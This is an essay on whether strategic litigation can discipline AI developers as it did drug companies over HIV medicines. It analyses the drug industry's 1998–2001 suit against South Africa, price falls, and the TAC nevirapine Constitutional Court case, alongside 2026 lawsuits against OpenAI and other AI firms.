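# Can strategic litigation discipline AI developers as it did drug companies over HIV medicines?

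## Strategic litigation, HIV medicines and AI developers: the background

Strategic litigation, also called public-interest litigation, is the use of a legal case to change law, policy or conduct beyond the claimant's own dispute. Between 1998 and about 2013, patients, campaigners and public-interest lawyers in several countries used it, along with complaints to regulators, to get HIV medicines to people who could not afford them. Claimants are now trying something similar with artificial intelligence (AI). On 12 November 2026 four US nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI in San Francisco to block their development of AI models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. The HIV campaigns are an obvious comparison because there too, people with little money went to court over a powerful technology controlled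 by a few large companies. How far the comparison holds depends on what the HIV cases achieved and how much of that came from the courts.

### What makes a lawsuit strategic

Strategic litigation has no agreed legal definition. In *Conceptualising strategic litigation*, the Dutch legal scholar van der Pas (2021) collected descriptions from twenty campaigning organisations and three legal databases, and found that almost a third of the database results gave no clear definition. From the rest, van der Pas built a definition with several necessary conditions. Someone must take legal action, or intend to, as a means to change something beyond the individual case or interest. They must also make tactical choices along the way, such as which court to approach or which argument to hold back for a later case. A suit can become strategic halfway through, for instance when an organisation takes it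 up on appeal. On this definition it cannot become strategic after judgment, however large its effects, because nobody was aiming at those effects while the case ran.

In *Retrofitters, pragmatists and activists*, Fraser and Stardust (2025) work from four features of strategic litigation that Ramsden and Gledhill set out in 2019. Strategic litigation seeks long-term outcomes beyond the original complaint. It suits a range of purposes. It has several objectives at once, some of them outside the court system, such as publicity or new legislation. It can take place in tribunals and international complaint bodies as well as ordinary courts. The last feature matters for HIV because South African campaigners took one of their main cases over drug prices to a competition regulator.

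In an ordinary damages suit, the claimant and lawyer seek only compensation. Strategic litigation has a different aim but can take the same legal form. Systemic Justice's *what makes litigation strategic* gives the example of the first damages action against Frontex, the EU border agency, which was part of a wider campaign over pushbacks of asylum seekers. A parent's suit against an AI company over a child's death is also, in form, a private claim for money. It looks more like strategic litigation when the organisation behind it is Tech Justice Law, a US litigation and advocacy group that had already filed a dozen complaints against OpenAI before it filed four more in October 2026.

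Companies litigate strategically too. In *Strategic Litigation in EU Law*, Cebulak, Morvillo and Salomon (2025) object to reserving the term "strategic litigation" for progressive causes. They point out that corporate actors brought more than 30% of climate cases between 1993 and 2022, and that drug companies have used EU law to push for deregulation. The best-known HIV case is also an example of strategic litigation by companies. In early 1998, some forty drug companies sued the South African government over a law meant to make medicines cheaper, and campaigners joined the case on the government's side.

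### HIV treatment between 1996 and 2000

Antiretrovirals (ARVs) are medicines that suppress HIV. Doctors give them in combinations of three or more, because the virus soon becomes resistant to a single drug. Triple therapy reached patients in rich countries in late 1996 (Ford, Calmy and Mills, *The first decade of antiretroviral therapy in Africa*, 2011) and turned a fatal infection into a manageable chronic illness.

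Around 2000, one in a thousand people with HIV in Africa had treatment, according to *Driving a decade of change* ('t Hoen, Berger and colleagues, 2011). Patent holders supplied almost all of the drugs, at $10,000 to $15,000 per patient per year. In South Africa, the number of people with HIV rose from 160,000 in 1990 to more than 4.2 million in 2000, according to SECTION27, a legal centre that grew out of the country's AIDS Law Project. South Africa's public health system had no antiretrovirals.

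According to *Access to Drugs for Treatment of Noncommunicable Diseases*, the companies chose roughly uniform prices worldwide because they worried that charging poor countries less would undercut their sales in rich markets. As a result, in 1998 the drugs cost more relative to income per head in South Africa than in Sweden or the United States.

Patents made this pricing possible. A patent gives its holder the right to stop others from making or selling an invention, usually for 20 years. Until the mid-1990s, countries could decide whether to grant patents on medicines. Half of the 98 members of the main international patent treaty excluded them, and Spain began granting product patents on medicines only in 1992. The TRIPS agreement, which came into force with the World Trade Organization in 1995, required every member to offer 20-year patents in all fields of technology, including medicines,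 though developing countries had some years to comply. India did not have to allow patents on medicines themselves until 2005, so its manufacturers could go on making generics, which are copies made by firms other than the patent holder.

't Hoen and colleagues argue that patents in a few producing countries could block the supply of antiretrovirals to scores of others, because most developing countries could not make the drugs and had to import them. They were answering people who argued at the time that patents could not be the obstacle in Africa, since nobody had patented the drugs in a number of African countries. Brazil's experience supports them on the link between patents and cost. Brazil ran the first large treatment programme in the developing world and made its own copies of unpatented drugs, but it had begun to grant medicine patents in 1996, nine years before it had to. At one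 point three patented medicines, out of 17 in the programme, took up 75% of its drug budget.

HIV treatment in poor countries faced opposition as well as high prices. Ford and colleagues describe how UN agencies, academics and major donors argued against paying for it because they thought prevention was better value and feared that weak health systems would lead to drug resistance. Campaigners in 2000 therefore faced both companies that charged too much and governments and donors that doubted treatment should be provided at all. The legal cases divide the same way, into disputes over price and disputes over whether to provide treatment. By 2011 more than five million people in developing countries were on treatment, and the price of the standard combination had fallen to close to $50 a year. Generic manufacturers, protesters, donors and litigants can all claim some credit for that fall.

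### Who can be sued over an AI system, and for what

A *developer* builds an AI system, and a *deployer* uses it on people. A bank that screens loan applications with software it has bought is a deployer, as is a welfare office that calculates debts automatically. OpenAI is both, because it trains the models behind ChatGPT and also runs the chatbot. The state can be sued as a deployer, but also for failing to regulate or provide something when it should have. HIV patients mostly sued governments for this second kind of failure.

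It matters in practice whether a claimant sues the deployer of an AI system or its developer. The deployer made the decision and usually holds the claimant's file. The developer knows how the system works and can change it for every customer at once, whereas a win against a single deployer may leave the product unchanged. Some claimants also sue the supplier. One of the cases over MiDAS, the system Michigan used to detect unemployment fraud, is *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, against a software company.

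The harms now in court fall into four broad groups. The first is injury to users, which is so far only alleged. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers a mother's suit alleging that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced further claims in October, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted 13 new complaints against the company in two days that month. Eight came from state attorneys general, who allege mainly that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. By 1 December a San Francisco judge had 33 coordinated suits against OpenAI before him, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

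Courts have dealt with wrongful automated decisions for longer, mostly in cases against governments. Fraser and Stardust discuss MiDAS, the Dutch system SyRI and Australia's Robodebt scheme, all of which governments used to find supposed overpayments of benefits. Each harmed tens or hundreds of thousands of people who were already poor. In the Robodebt settlement, the government agreed to repay more than 751 million Australian dollars and withdraw debt notices worth more than a billion dollars.

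Discrimination can look similar, since it also often involves an automated refusal, but the legal complaint is different. A hiring or lending system may apply its criteria without error and still reject one group far more often than another, and the discrimination shows up only when someone compares results across groups. In 2023 the job applicant Derek Mobley sued Workday, a maker of hiring software, alleging that its screening tools disadvantaged applicants by race, age and disability.

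The remaining group concerns harm to people who never used the system. On 10 February 2026 an eighteen-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at the local secondary school. Chiang (2026) reported in September that students and staff were adding 30 suits against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, to seven that victims' families had already filed in a California federal court (*OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*). OpenAI responded with dozens of motions to dismiss (Weichel 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). It has since failed to keep the attacker's ChatGPT logs secret (Global News, *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*).

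The nonprofits' suit of November 2026 differs from these cases because its main subject is a catastrophe that has not happened. According to *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies* (Dino, 2026), it alleges risks to public health and to computer systems. It asks for a freeze on new frontier models until safety guardrails and public accountability are in place, according to Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI* (2026). It is also the clearest example of strategic litigation among the AI cases, because the groups want to change how an entire industry behaves.

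HIV patients went to court because they wanted a product they could not get, whereas most people suing AI developers say the product hurt them or want less of it. The welfare cases come closest to the HIV cases, since those claimants were seeking something they were entitled to receive.

### The procedural terms

A handful of terms recur in all of these cases.

- A *cause of action* is the legal ground for a claim, such as negligence or breach of a consumer law. Each has its own list of things the claimant must prove. A person can suffer real harm and still have no cause of action that fits it.
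- *Standing* is the right to bring a particular case. US federal courts ask for a concrete injury, past or imminent, that the defendant caused and that the court can remedy. State courts set their own rules. India is more generous: as van der Pas notes, a member of the public there can sue on behalf of people who cannot reach a court themselves.
- An *injunction* is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. A freeze on model development would be one. Damages, by contrast, are money for harm already done.
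- In a *class action* one or a few people sue for a whole group with the same complaint. Robodebt was a class action. The 33 San Francisco suits are not: one judge manages them together, but each claimant keeps a separate case.
- A *settlement* is an agreement that ends a case, usually before any judge decides who was right.
- A *precedent* is a ruling on a point of law that other courts must follow in later cases. Rulings of appeal courts normally have this force. A trial judge's ruling may persuade other judges but does not bind them.

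An injured claimant may do very well out of a settlement, but it sets no precedent, so the next claimant starts from nothing. The cost of litigation pushes many people towards settling. Fraser and Stardust add that in Australia the loser may also have to pay the winner's legal costs, which is a serious threat to anyone suing a government or a large company.

### Three tests of discipline

"Discipline" could mean almost anything that a company dislikes. ALT Advisory's *Strategic Litigation Toolkit*, a guide for digital-rights lawyers, warns them not to confuse success in court with impact outside it, and the same caution applies when judging the HIV cases or the AI ones. Three tests make the word more exact:

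1. Did prices or terms change? For a drug company this means what patients and health services paid, and who could buy. For an AI company it means the conditions on which people use the system or are subject to it: its price, its age limits, what data it collects, what compensation it pays.
2. Did conduct change? A drug company might license its patents to competitors. An AI developer might test a model for longer, alter its design, or withdraw it.
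3. Did an enforceable duty remain afterwards? This could be a precedent, a court order, or a settlement that a court can enforce. The question is whether anyone could take the company back to court if it returned to its old ways.

Robodebt illustrates how a case can do well on some tests and poorly on another, although the defendant was a government. The terms changed a great deal for the people with debt notices. Conduct changed too, since Fraser and Stardust credit the threat of liability with finally moving the government. The result on the third test is much weaker, because the judge's settlement orders produced no binding law on automated decisions.

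None of the tests shows conclusively what caused a change. Fraser and Stardust have a reasonable argument for crediting the Robodebt litigation, because earlier tribunal decisions, press reports, an ombudsman's report and a Senate committee had not stopped the scheme. In the case of HIV medicines, the lawsuits, protests, cheap generics and donor money all arrived within a few years of one another, so the order of events is much less help in identifying the cause.

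## The drug industry's failed lawsuit against South Africa and the fall in prices

The most famous court case over HIV medicines is the one drug companies brought against South Africa in 1998. They dropped it in April 2001, before any judge had ruled on whether the country's new medicines law was valid. During the last year of the case, the lowest price offered for HIV treatment fell by more than 95%. The case's contribution to that fall is unclear, because Indian manufacturers, protesters and the companies' own discount schemes were also pushing prices down in the same months.

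### What the law allowed

Private doctors and hospitals in South Africa treated 20% of the population in the 1990s but accounted for 80% of the country's health spending, according to Heywood's 2001 account, *Debunking 'Conglomo-talk'*. Heywood ran the AIDS Law Project and was an officer of the campaign that opposed the companies, so the account is partisan. It is also the most detailed account and quotes heavily from the court papers.

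In November 1997, President Nelson Mandela signed an amendment to the country's medicines law that Parliament had passed to bring costs down. The companies objected most to section 15C of the Parliament of South Africa's *Medicines and Related Substances Control Amendment Act* (1997). It let the health minister decide that a South African patent gave its owner no control over medicine that the owner, or someone with its permission, had already put on the market.

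If a company sold the same pill for ten rand in South Africa and four rand abroad, an importer could use section 15C to buy it abroad and bring it home without the company's permission. This is called *parallel importation*. Health-e News' *A guide to surviving the court case* explains that it rests on the idea that a patent holder's rights over a particular pill are "exhausted" once someone has bought it.

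Section 15C did not cover generic copies. Health-e News' *Don't expect a flood of cheap AIDS medicine* gives the example of AZT, an early antiretroviral. The government could shop around the world for the cheapest AZT made by the patent holder, GlaxoSmithKline, but could not buy the version that the Indian manufacturer Cipla sold for a tenth of Glaxo's price. That required a *compulsory licence*, which is government permission to make or import a patented product without the patent holder's consent, for a fee. South Africa's Patents Act already provided for such licences. Some accounts, including SARPN's *Pharmaceuticals, Patents, Polemics and Pretoria*, wrongly treat the 1997 law as the source of the power to license generics.

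The amendment also required pharmacists to dispense a generic in place of a branded drug whose patent had expired, unless the patient refused or the prescriber ruled it out. It set up a pricing committee and required manufacturers to sell to all private buyers at a single published price. These measures covered far more medicines than section 15C but attracted much less attention.

### The companies' arguments

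On 18 February 1998 the Pharmaceutical Manufacturers' Association (PMA), the industry's trade body, and some forty companies filed papers in the Pretoria High Court. They asked for an interim order keeping the main sections out of force and a declaration that those sections were unconstitutional.

Their case had a constitutional part and an international part. On the constitution, the PMA's counsel, Fanie Cilliers, argued that the amendment let the minister permit what the Patents Act prohibited. He also said that compulsory generic substitution violated rights to property, equality and freedom of expression, as the South African news agency Sapa (2001) reported from the hearing. According to the PMA, section 15C permitted the "abrogation of all patent rights" at the minister's discretion (Health-e News, *Hopes of millions pinned on court case*).

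The wording of Section 15C gave the companies some reason to worry. It opens with a general power to set conditions for the supply of cheaper medicines, and mentions parallel imports only as one use of that power. A minister could have tried to read it as a power to override any patent. The campaigners saw the problem too, and their lawyers proposed that, if the court found the clause too broad, it should limit the clause to parallel imports instead of striking it down. Just before the case ended, the government also told the court in writing that it meant to use the clause only for parallel imports.

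The companies said that parallel imports broke the TRIPS agreement. This was hard to argue, because Article 6 of TRIPS keeps the exhaustion of patent rights out of disputes under the agreement, and the United States and many European countries practised parallel importing. Heywood thinks the companies were using South Africa's constitution to get protection that TRIPS did not give them, and to warn off other developing countries.

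The companies might well have lost. The campaigners' lawyers argued that courts apply only a weak test to most of the rights the companies relied on, upholding a law if it has a legitimate purpose and can rationally be expected to serve it. *1998* (2009), a short history by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), also calls the companies' legal position weak. But MSF campaigned against the suit, and nobody can say what the judge would have decided.

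At first the US government backed the companies, putting South Africa on a trade watch list and withholding trade benefits. American activists then disrupted Vice-President Al Gore's campaign events, and by September 1999 the two governments had reached an understanding. In May 2000 President Bill Clinton signed an order against trade pressure on sub-Saharan African countries that sought cheaper HIV drugs within the TRIPS rules. The industry had therefore lost much of its political support almost a year before the main hearing.

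Meanwhile the suit kept the law from taking effect. The health ministry lacked the staff to answer the court papers promptly and asked for postponements, and the companies readily agreed. Heywood cites an estimate that the delay to generic substitution alone was worth one to two million rand a day to the industry. A company can profit from a suit like this even if it eventually loses.

### The Treatment Action Campaign's evidence

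Activists founded the Treatment Action Campaign (TAC), a South African group, in December 1998 to demand affordable HIV treatment. In January 2001, a PMA official told the group the hearing date. Lawyers warned that joining as a full party would delay the hearing, so TAC asked to be an *amicus curiae*, or friend of the court. An amicus is not a party to the case but offers the court information or arguments that the parties have not put forward.

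The companies refused to consent to the TAC taking part in the case. Their attorney wrote that the case did not relate particularly to AIDS medication, and Heywood considers this letter arguably the turning point. To take part, the TAC now only had to show that the attorney was wrong. It filed statements from twelve people living with or affected by HIV, who described what it meant to need medicines they could not afford. It also filed a clinician's description of how well the drugs worked, which the companies could dispute only by attacking their own products. They did not dispute it, which left price as the main question.

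The TAC then disputed the usual justification for high prices, the cost of research. It told the court that the companies had recovered their research costs many times over, and that it had repeatedly asked Glaxo Wellcome and Pfizer for their figures but received none. Mirryena Deeb, the PMA's chief executive, replied that who had paid for the research was "wholly irrelevant".

On 6 March 2001 Judge Bernard Ngoepe admitted the TAC to the case. Cilliers, for the companies, had asked for at least four months to answer the TAC's evidence, but the judge gave them about three weeks. This procedural ruling was the closest the case came to a judgment.

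The companies argued in their answer that without reasonable returns the search for HIV treatments would stop. The TAC replied with evidence from James Love, a US campaigner on drug patents, about the actual cost of research and how much of it governments funded. Students at Yale and the University of Minnesota helped trace two antiretrovirals, d4T and abacavir, to publicly funded work at their universities, which had later licensed the compounds to drug companies.

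This evidence seriously weakened the claim that a high price simply repays the inventor. It did not show how much the companies had spent turning the compounds into approved medicines, and the judge never had to weigh the evidence. Africa accounted for about 0.6% of the industry's global sales, according to Business Report's *PMA withdrawal hailed as victory for poor nations*, while Health-e News put sub-Saharan Africa's share at 1.3%. On either figure, African patients were paying for very little research. The fear of undercutting prices in rich countries, which Salon (2001) also reported, is a more convincing motive than recovering research costs.

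The clearest link between the lawsuit and lower prices is the PMA's disclosure of discounts. To show that the law was unnecessary, the PMA gave the court details of discounts that companies had offered the government, which had denied receiving any concrete offers. This was a mistake, because the TAC now knew the prices and demanded them for private patients as well, starting with Bristol-Myers Squibb, which gave way. Heywood writes that the monthly cost of triple therapy in South Africa fell from about 3,000 rand to 1,500 rand during the TAC's involvement, although the same article elsewhere reports a fall to a third of the earlier cost.

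### The withdrawal of 19 April 2001

The companies had been looking for a way to end the case for some time. *Drug giants back down* (Beresford, 2001) reports that Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, told President Thabo Mbeki in February that five of the largest wanted to settle. By then the TAC had called for worldwide protests, but the court had not yet admitted it to the case. Demonstrators protested in 30 cities on 5 March, the day the hearing opened. The companies argued among themselves until the case resumed in April, and on 19 April their lawyers told Judge Ngoepe that they were withdrawing.

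Heywood called the withdrawal unconditional and said the government had conceded nothing. Deeb called it a negotiated settlement, under which the government would respect TRIPS and consult the industry on the detailed regulations (Health-e News' *First step in journey to cheaper drugs*). Both were partly right. The government did promise consultation, and the health minister's statement, GCIS's *Drug Companies Withdraw Case Against SA Government* (2001), uses the word "settlement". But the law's text did not change, and a promise to respect TRIPS added little to what the government had always said. The companies paid the government's legal costs but not the TAC's.

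The case ended without a judgment, so it set no precedent. The companies had accepted no duty to lower prices, and nobody could take them back to court if they raised prices again. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a developer's suit to block a new AI law, with the people the law protects joining on the government's side.

### How far prices fell

Most of the figures for triple therapy come from *Access to Medicines Activism* (Baker 2020), by a US law professor sympathetic to the campaigners.

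| Date | Who was selling | Price per patient per year |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2000 | Patent holders, international price | $10,439 |
| September 2000 | Cipla, first offer | $800 |
| February 2001 | Cipla, second offer | from $350 |
| September 2017 | Generic makers, a newer once-daily pill | about $75 |

The $75 pill is a better treatment than the earlier combinations, and its equivalent in the United States can cost $54,876 a year.

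These are the lowest offers at each date, and many patients paid more. In South Africa, 1,500 rand a month was roughly $2,000 a year at the exchange rate of the time. That was a great improvement, but it was still nearly six times what Cipla had offered a few weeks earlier, and patents were keeping Cipla's copies out of the country.

### What caused the fall

Drug companies had begun offering discounts before the hearing. In May 2000 five companies announced a scheme with UNAIDS, the UN's AIDS programme, to cut prices in poor countries. They gave no figures and negotiated one country and one drug at a time. Their conditions included respect for their patents. By March 2002 prices under the scheme had dropped by 80 to 90%, but it had reached only 35,500 patients.

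Cipla would very probably have made both offers even if the PMA had never sued. Indian law still allowed the company to copy the drugs. Its chairman, Yusuf Hamied, made the first offer at a European Commission conference in Brussels and the second, lower one after Love asked for a better price. Baker treats the $350 offer as the most important event in the story.

The patent holders' next round of price cuts is harder to explain because it came within two months of Cipla's offer and within four weeks of the hearing. Merck offered large reductions on two drugs as the hearing began, according to HIV Treatment Bulletin's *South African court battle damages drug industry's image*. On 14 March 2001 Bristol-Myers Squibb offered two of its drugs to sub-Saharan Africa for a dollar a day and promised not to enforce its patent on d4T there. Abbott followed on 27 March. Baker attributes the Bristol-Myers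 Squibb decision mainly to Cipla's price, pressure from MSF, and the anger of Yale students about a drug their university had discovered.

The lawsuit probably made these price cuts bigger and quicker. It gave protesters around the world a date to organize around and companies to blame, and it made enforcing an HIV patent in Africa look shameful just as a cheap alternative appeared. *In the High Court of South Africa, Case No. 4138/98* (Barnard 2002) likewise attributes the companies' withdrawal of the suit to an avalanche of bad publicity. The suit helped the campaign without a court ruling, largely because the companies' decision to sue was foolish.

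Writers on the case disagree about how much it achieved. Heywood credits the international campaign around it with lowering South African prices. SARPN is much more pessimistic, arguing that the law was weakened and left generics subject to patents. Health-e News reported that the companies used the adjournment in March and April to lobby the UN and governments, offering cheap drugs in return for support against generic manufacturers. If so, the companies offered the discounts partly to defend their patents.

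The boldest claim made for the lawsuit is that it led to the Doha Declaration, which the members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) adopted in November 2001. The declaration confirmed that each country may decide on what grounds to grant compulsory licences and may allow parallel imports. It also called for a way round a TRIPS rule that made it hard to produce drugs under a compulsory licence in one country for patients in another. Ellen 't Hoen, who advised MSF on patents at the time, says that there would have been no declaration without the South African case (SECTION27's *Taking on Goliath*). In a 2025 speech, 't Hoen made a weaker claim, listing the case as one of several trade disputes that played a very important role (Medicines Law & Policy's *The Role of Activism in Shaping Law and Policies* (2025)). The weaker claim seems safer, because campaigners had put access to medicines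 on the WTO's agenda by 1999 and a US complaint against Brazil's licensing rules raised the same questions.

Prices had already collapsed when ministers met in Doha, so their declaration cannot have caused the first fall. It instead gave governments a stronger legal basis for buying Indian copies of patented drugs, and several used it.

Donor money also came too late to explain the events of 2000 and 2001. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria and PEPFAR, the US president's AIDS programme, started paying for treatment on a large scale only in the following years. Total HIV spending in low- and middle-income countries rose from $4 billion in 2000 to $19.9 billion in 2016. In Baker's view, cheap generics made that funding possible, since few donors would have paid $10,000 a patient. Once the money arrived, large and steady orders presumably helped push prices down further.

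### Why a ready substitute mattered

A lawsuit that removes an obstacle is only as useful as what the obstacle was blocking. Here, it was blocking drugs that Cipla could already make. They contained the same active ingredients as the originals, so there was little doubt that they would work. The court did not have to order anyone to invent or design anything.

The substitute mattered even where patents kept it off the market. Its price showed roughly what the drugs cost to make, so companies charging $10,000 appeared to be doing so by choice. The substitute also made compulsory licences a real threat, because a government could name a manufacturer ready to use one. Cipla asked South Africa for such a licence in March 2001, while the PMA's case was in progress. A company facing a compulsory licence may prefer to cut its price to keep its exclusive rights.

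Brazil had won lower prices without a lawsuit by threatening companies with compulsory licences. The threat was believable because Brazil already made its own copies of other antiretrovirals. In October 2000 the TAC's chairperson, Zackie Achmat, brought 5,000 tablets of generic fluconazole, a drug for fungal infections common in people with AIDS, from Thailand to South Africa, openly defying Pfizer's patent. Pfizer, already under pressure over the drug's price, eventually donated it to the public health service.

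Most people suing AI developers have no such substitute. If a court ordered a company to stop offering a chatbot that harms teenagers, a proven safe one might not be available at a thirtieth of the price. The claimants would then depend on the defendant or a competitor to build it.

### What the government did next

On the day of the withdrawal, journalists asked the health minister, Manto Tshabalala-Msimang, whether South Africa would now import generic antiretrovirals. She answered that using antiretrovirals was not government policy and would not be for the foreseeable future. The official reason for this policy was price. Mbeki had also publicly entertained the views of "AIDS dissidents", who denied that HIV causes AIDS.

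The law took years to come into force. The minister promised draft regulations within weeks and published them in June 2001, but the final rules, including one on parallel imports, appeared only in April 2003 (Government Gazette's *General Regulations Made in Terms of the Medicines and Related Substances Act* (2003)). Parts of the 1997 amendment took effect only in May 2004 and July 2005, according to the amendment history in the Parliament of South Africa's *Medicines and Related Substances Control Act, 1965* (1965). The industry's suit caused a little over three years of the delay, and the government caused much of the rest.

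Twenty years after parliament passed section 15C, SECTION27 found that the government had never used it to import a cheaper medicine. The clause at the centre of the lawsuit therefore did nothing directly for HIV patients. Generic substitution had more potential, and a newspaper estimate in 2001 forecast savings of 2.5 billion rand a year. But generic versions of patented antiretrovirals still needed licences, and it took a complaint to the competition authorities, begun in 2002, to make the companies grant them.

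The case did leave the campaigners with one useful document, the government's reply to the companies, in which the health department's director-general, Ayanda Ntsaluba, swore that price was what prevented the use of antiretrovirals in public hospitals. That claim became harder to maintain as prices fell. The TAC, which had just helped to defend the government, brought its next major case against it, over the drug nevirapine.

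## Right-to-health cases that bound governments

The TAC's nevirapine case is the best-known example of a court ordering a government to provide HIV medicine. Courts in Latin America were already issuing similar orders, usually for one patient at a time. Nearly all the defendants in these cases were governments or the bodies that ran public health cover, and the courts did not order any drug company to cut its prices or give up a patent. But claimants won most of the cases, and why they won helps show which claims about AI could take the same route.

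### The dispute over nevirapine

Nevirapine is an antiretroviral that lowers the risk of a mother passing HIV to her baby at birth. The mother takes one tablet when labour starts, and the baby gets a few drops within 72 hours. South Africa's drug regulator, the Medicines Control Council, registered it in 1998. In July 2000 the manufacturer offered it to the government free for five years. The government estimated that about 70,000 children a year were catching HIV from their mothers.

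In August 2000 South Africa's health minister announced that each province would choose two research sites, and that no other public hospital or clinic would get nevirapine to prevent mother-to-child transmission of HIV. The first sites opened only in May 2001, for a planned two years, and the programme covered about 10% of public-sector births. Private doctors could prescribe nevirapine to any pregnant patient who needed it, but doctors at public hospitals outside the sites could not. In *Minister of Health v Treatment Action Campaign (No 2)* (2002), the Constitutional Court of South Africa noted that the two sides did not seriously dispute the essential facts.

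On 17 July 2001 the applicants' attorney asked the minister to justify the restriction in law or lift it. She replied on 6 August with a list of concerns about the drug's safety and efficacy, and promised nothing. On 21 August the TAC, the doctor Haroon Saloojee and the Children's Rights Centre applied to the High Court in Pretoria. They sued the minister and the provincial health ministers, but later dropped the Western Cape's minister, whose province had its own plan to expand supply.

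The applicants wanted public doctors to be free to prescribe nevirapine wherever they judged it medically necessary, and a national programme with clear deadlines to prevent mother-to-child transmission. The High Court granted most of this on 14 December 2001 and ordered the government to submit its revised policy to the court for review. The government appealed, and the Constitutional Court heard the case in May 2002 and ruled unanimously on 5 July.

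### Reasonableness review

Section 27 of South Africa's constitution gives everyone the right of access to health care services and requires the state to take "reasonable legislative and other measures, within its available resources" to achieve it progressively. Section 28 gives every child a right to basic health care services, with no mention of resources.

*Reasonableness review* is the test the Constitutional Court built on section 27 and a matching section on housing. The judges ask whether a government programme is a reasonable way to fulfil the right with the money available, not whether it is the best way or whether a particular claimant has received enough.

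The court had used the test twice before. In *Soobramoney* (1997), it rejected a claim for kidney dialysis because the claimant had not shown that the state had breached its duties. In *Grootboom* (2000), it upheld a claim by people with no land and no shelter because the housing programme around Cape Town made no provision for them. *Grootboom* supplied the rules that decided the nevirapine dispute. A reasonable programme cannot ignore the people whose needs are most urgent or exclude a significant part of society.

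This test is stricter than the weak one that the TAC's lawyers had wanted the court to apply to the drug companies' arguments. The pilot sites would easily have passed the weaker test. The judges accepted that it made sense to study costs, staffing and infant feeding at a few sites. They still found the policy unreasonable, because the government had not separated the need to evaluate a programme from the need to treat people in the meantime. The delay harmed women who lived far from a site and could not pay a private doctor.

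The judges also held that a public programme of this kind cannot be reasonable unless the government makes its contents known to the people who run it and the patients who depend on it. Only three of the nine provinces had publicly announced plans to extend access to the drug, even after the TAC's letter and hundreds of pages of court papers.

### Why the government's reasons failed

The government gave four reasons for keeping nevirapine to the pilot sites.

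The government doubted the drug's efficacy because of breastfeeding. A baby who escapes infection at birth can still catch HIV from its mother's milk, and Ntsaluba, again the health department's main witness, swore that this cancelled out the drug's benefit. The judges found that his own data did not support him. Some babies were infected later but others were not, so the drug saved lives even when mothers breastfed.

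Drug resistance was a more reasonable worry, since a single dose can leave behind strains of HIV that the drug no longer suppresses. The judges thought this resistance was likely to be temporary, and that the risk was "well worth running" because an infected child had so little chance of survival.

The government had almost no support for its safety argument. The World Health Organization had recommended this use of nevirapine in January 2001, and the Medicines Control Council had approved it by April. The evidence of harm concerned patients who took the drug continuously. The government was also already giving it to mothers at its own sites, which would have been indefensible if it had believed the drug was dangerous.

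The government's strongest argument was that it lacked capacity. It wanted to supply nevirapine only as part of a full package of counselling, HIV testing, formula milk, vitamins, antibiotics and follow-up, which many clinics could not provide. The applicants avoided this problem by asking for the drug only where testing and counselling already existed, and there was good evidence that these were common. According to figures compiled by a health researcher, Professor Schneider, between 61% and 97% of fixed clinics offered HIV counselling, depending on the province. Testing varied much more, from 15% of clinics in the Northern Province to all of them in three others. Existing counsellors would need some extra training, but the full course took only 15 hours.

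Money was also less of a problem by the time the court ruled. The government had told the judges that its main HIV budget was rising from 350 million rand in 2001/2 to 1 billion the following year.

The applicants probably won because of how they framed their claim. They asked for a drug that the state could get for free, to be prescribed by doctors it already employed in clinics that already counselled patients. If they had demanded the full package at every clinic in the country, the government would have had a serious argument about cost, and *Soobramoney* suggests that it might have won.

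### The refusal to set a minimum core

The Institute for Democracy in South Africa and the Community Law Centre, which joined the case as friends of the court, argued that the right to health care has a *minimum core*, a basic level of service that every person in need can demand at once. The idea comes from the UN committee that monitors the treaty on economic and social rights. In 1990 the committee said that a state is presumed to be in breach of the treaty if many of its people lack essential food, basic shelter or primary health care. The state can excuse itself only by showing that it has made every effort to meet these needs first.

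The two organisations based their argument on the constitution's wording. Section 27 states a right in its first subsection and a duty in its second, and only the duty mentions available resources. The organisations concluded that the right exists independently and is not limited by resources. The judges disagreed because the second subsection requires the state to realise "each of these rights", so its limits apply to the first. They also thought that nobody could give everyone even a core service immediately, and said that courts lack the means to work out what the core should contain or how to spend public money. But they accepted that evidence about a minimum core might help to show that a programme is unreasonable.

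The choice of reasonableness review over a minimum core affected what claimants could win. With a minimum core, a pregnant woman with HIV could have sued for treatment, and the state would have had to justify refusing her. Under reasonableness review she could win only a better policy, which might take years to reach her if her clinic had no testing or counselling. Some legal scholars, notably David Bilchitz, object that a court cannot tell whether measures are reasonable until it has decided what people are entitled to. The judges' caution is easier to defend as a view about what courts are suited to do. They could see that a ban on prescribing a free drug was wrong without designing a health system, and a minimum core would have pushed them towards designing one.

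### The order of 5 July 2002

The government also argued that under the separation of powers, the division of work between parliament, ministers and courts, the judges could declare the policy unconstitutional but could not order the government to change it. The judges replied that even a declaration affects policy and can cost money, and that the constitution itself requires courts to intrude when the state breaches a right. They surveyed the United States, India, Germany, Canada and the United Kingdom, and found no suggestion in any of them that an injunction against the state breaches the separation of powers.

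They then ordered the government to do four things without delay:

- lift the restrictions on nevirapine at public hospitals and clinics outside the research sites;
- make the drug available there when the doctor, in consultation with the head of the facility, judged it medically necessary;
- train counsellors in its use where they needed training;
- take reasonable measures to extend testing and counselling throughout the public health sector.

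The government could change its methods if it found equally good or better ones. The judges left formula milk out of the order because bottle-feeding is dangerous without clean water and they thought the evidence insufficient.

The judges also removed the High Court's requirement that the government bring its revised policy back for checking. They agreed that courts have the power to supervise but saw no need for it here: "The government has always respected and executed orders of this Court." This was generous to a government that had held out for a year and had tried to suspend the High Court's order during the appeal. The judges had some grounds for optimism, since Gauteng and KwaZulu-Natal were by then extending supply. But according to *Minister of Health v Treatment Action Campaign (TAC)*, a summary by the human-rights network ESCR-Net, campaigners later had to bring contempt proceedings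 against one province.

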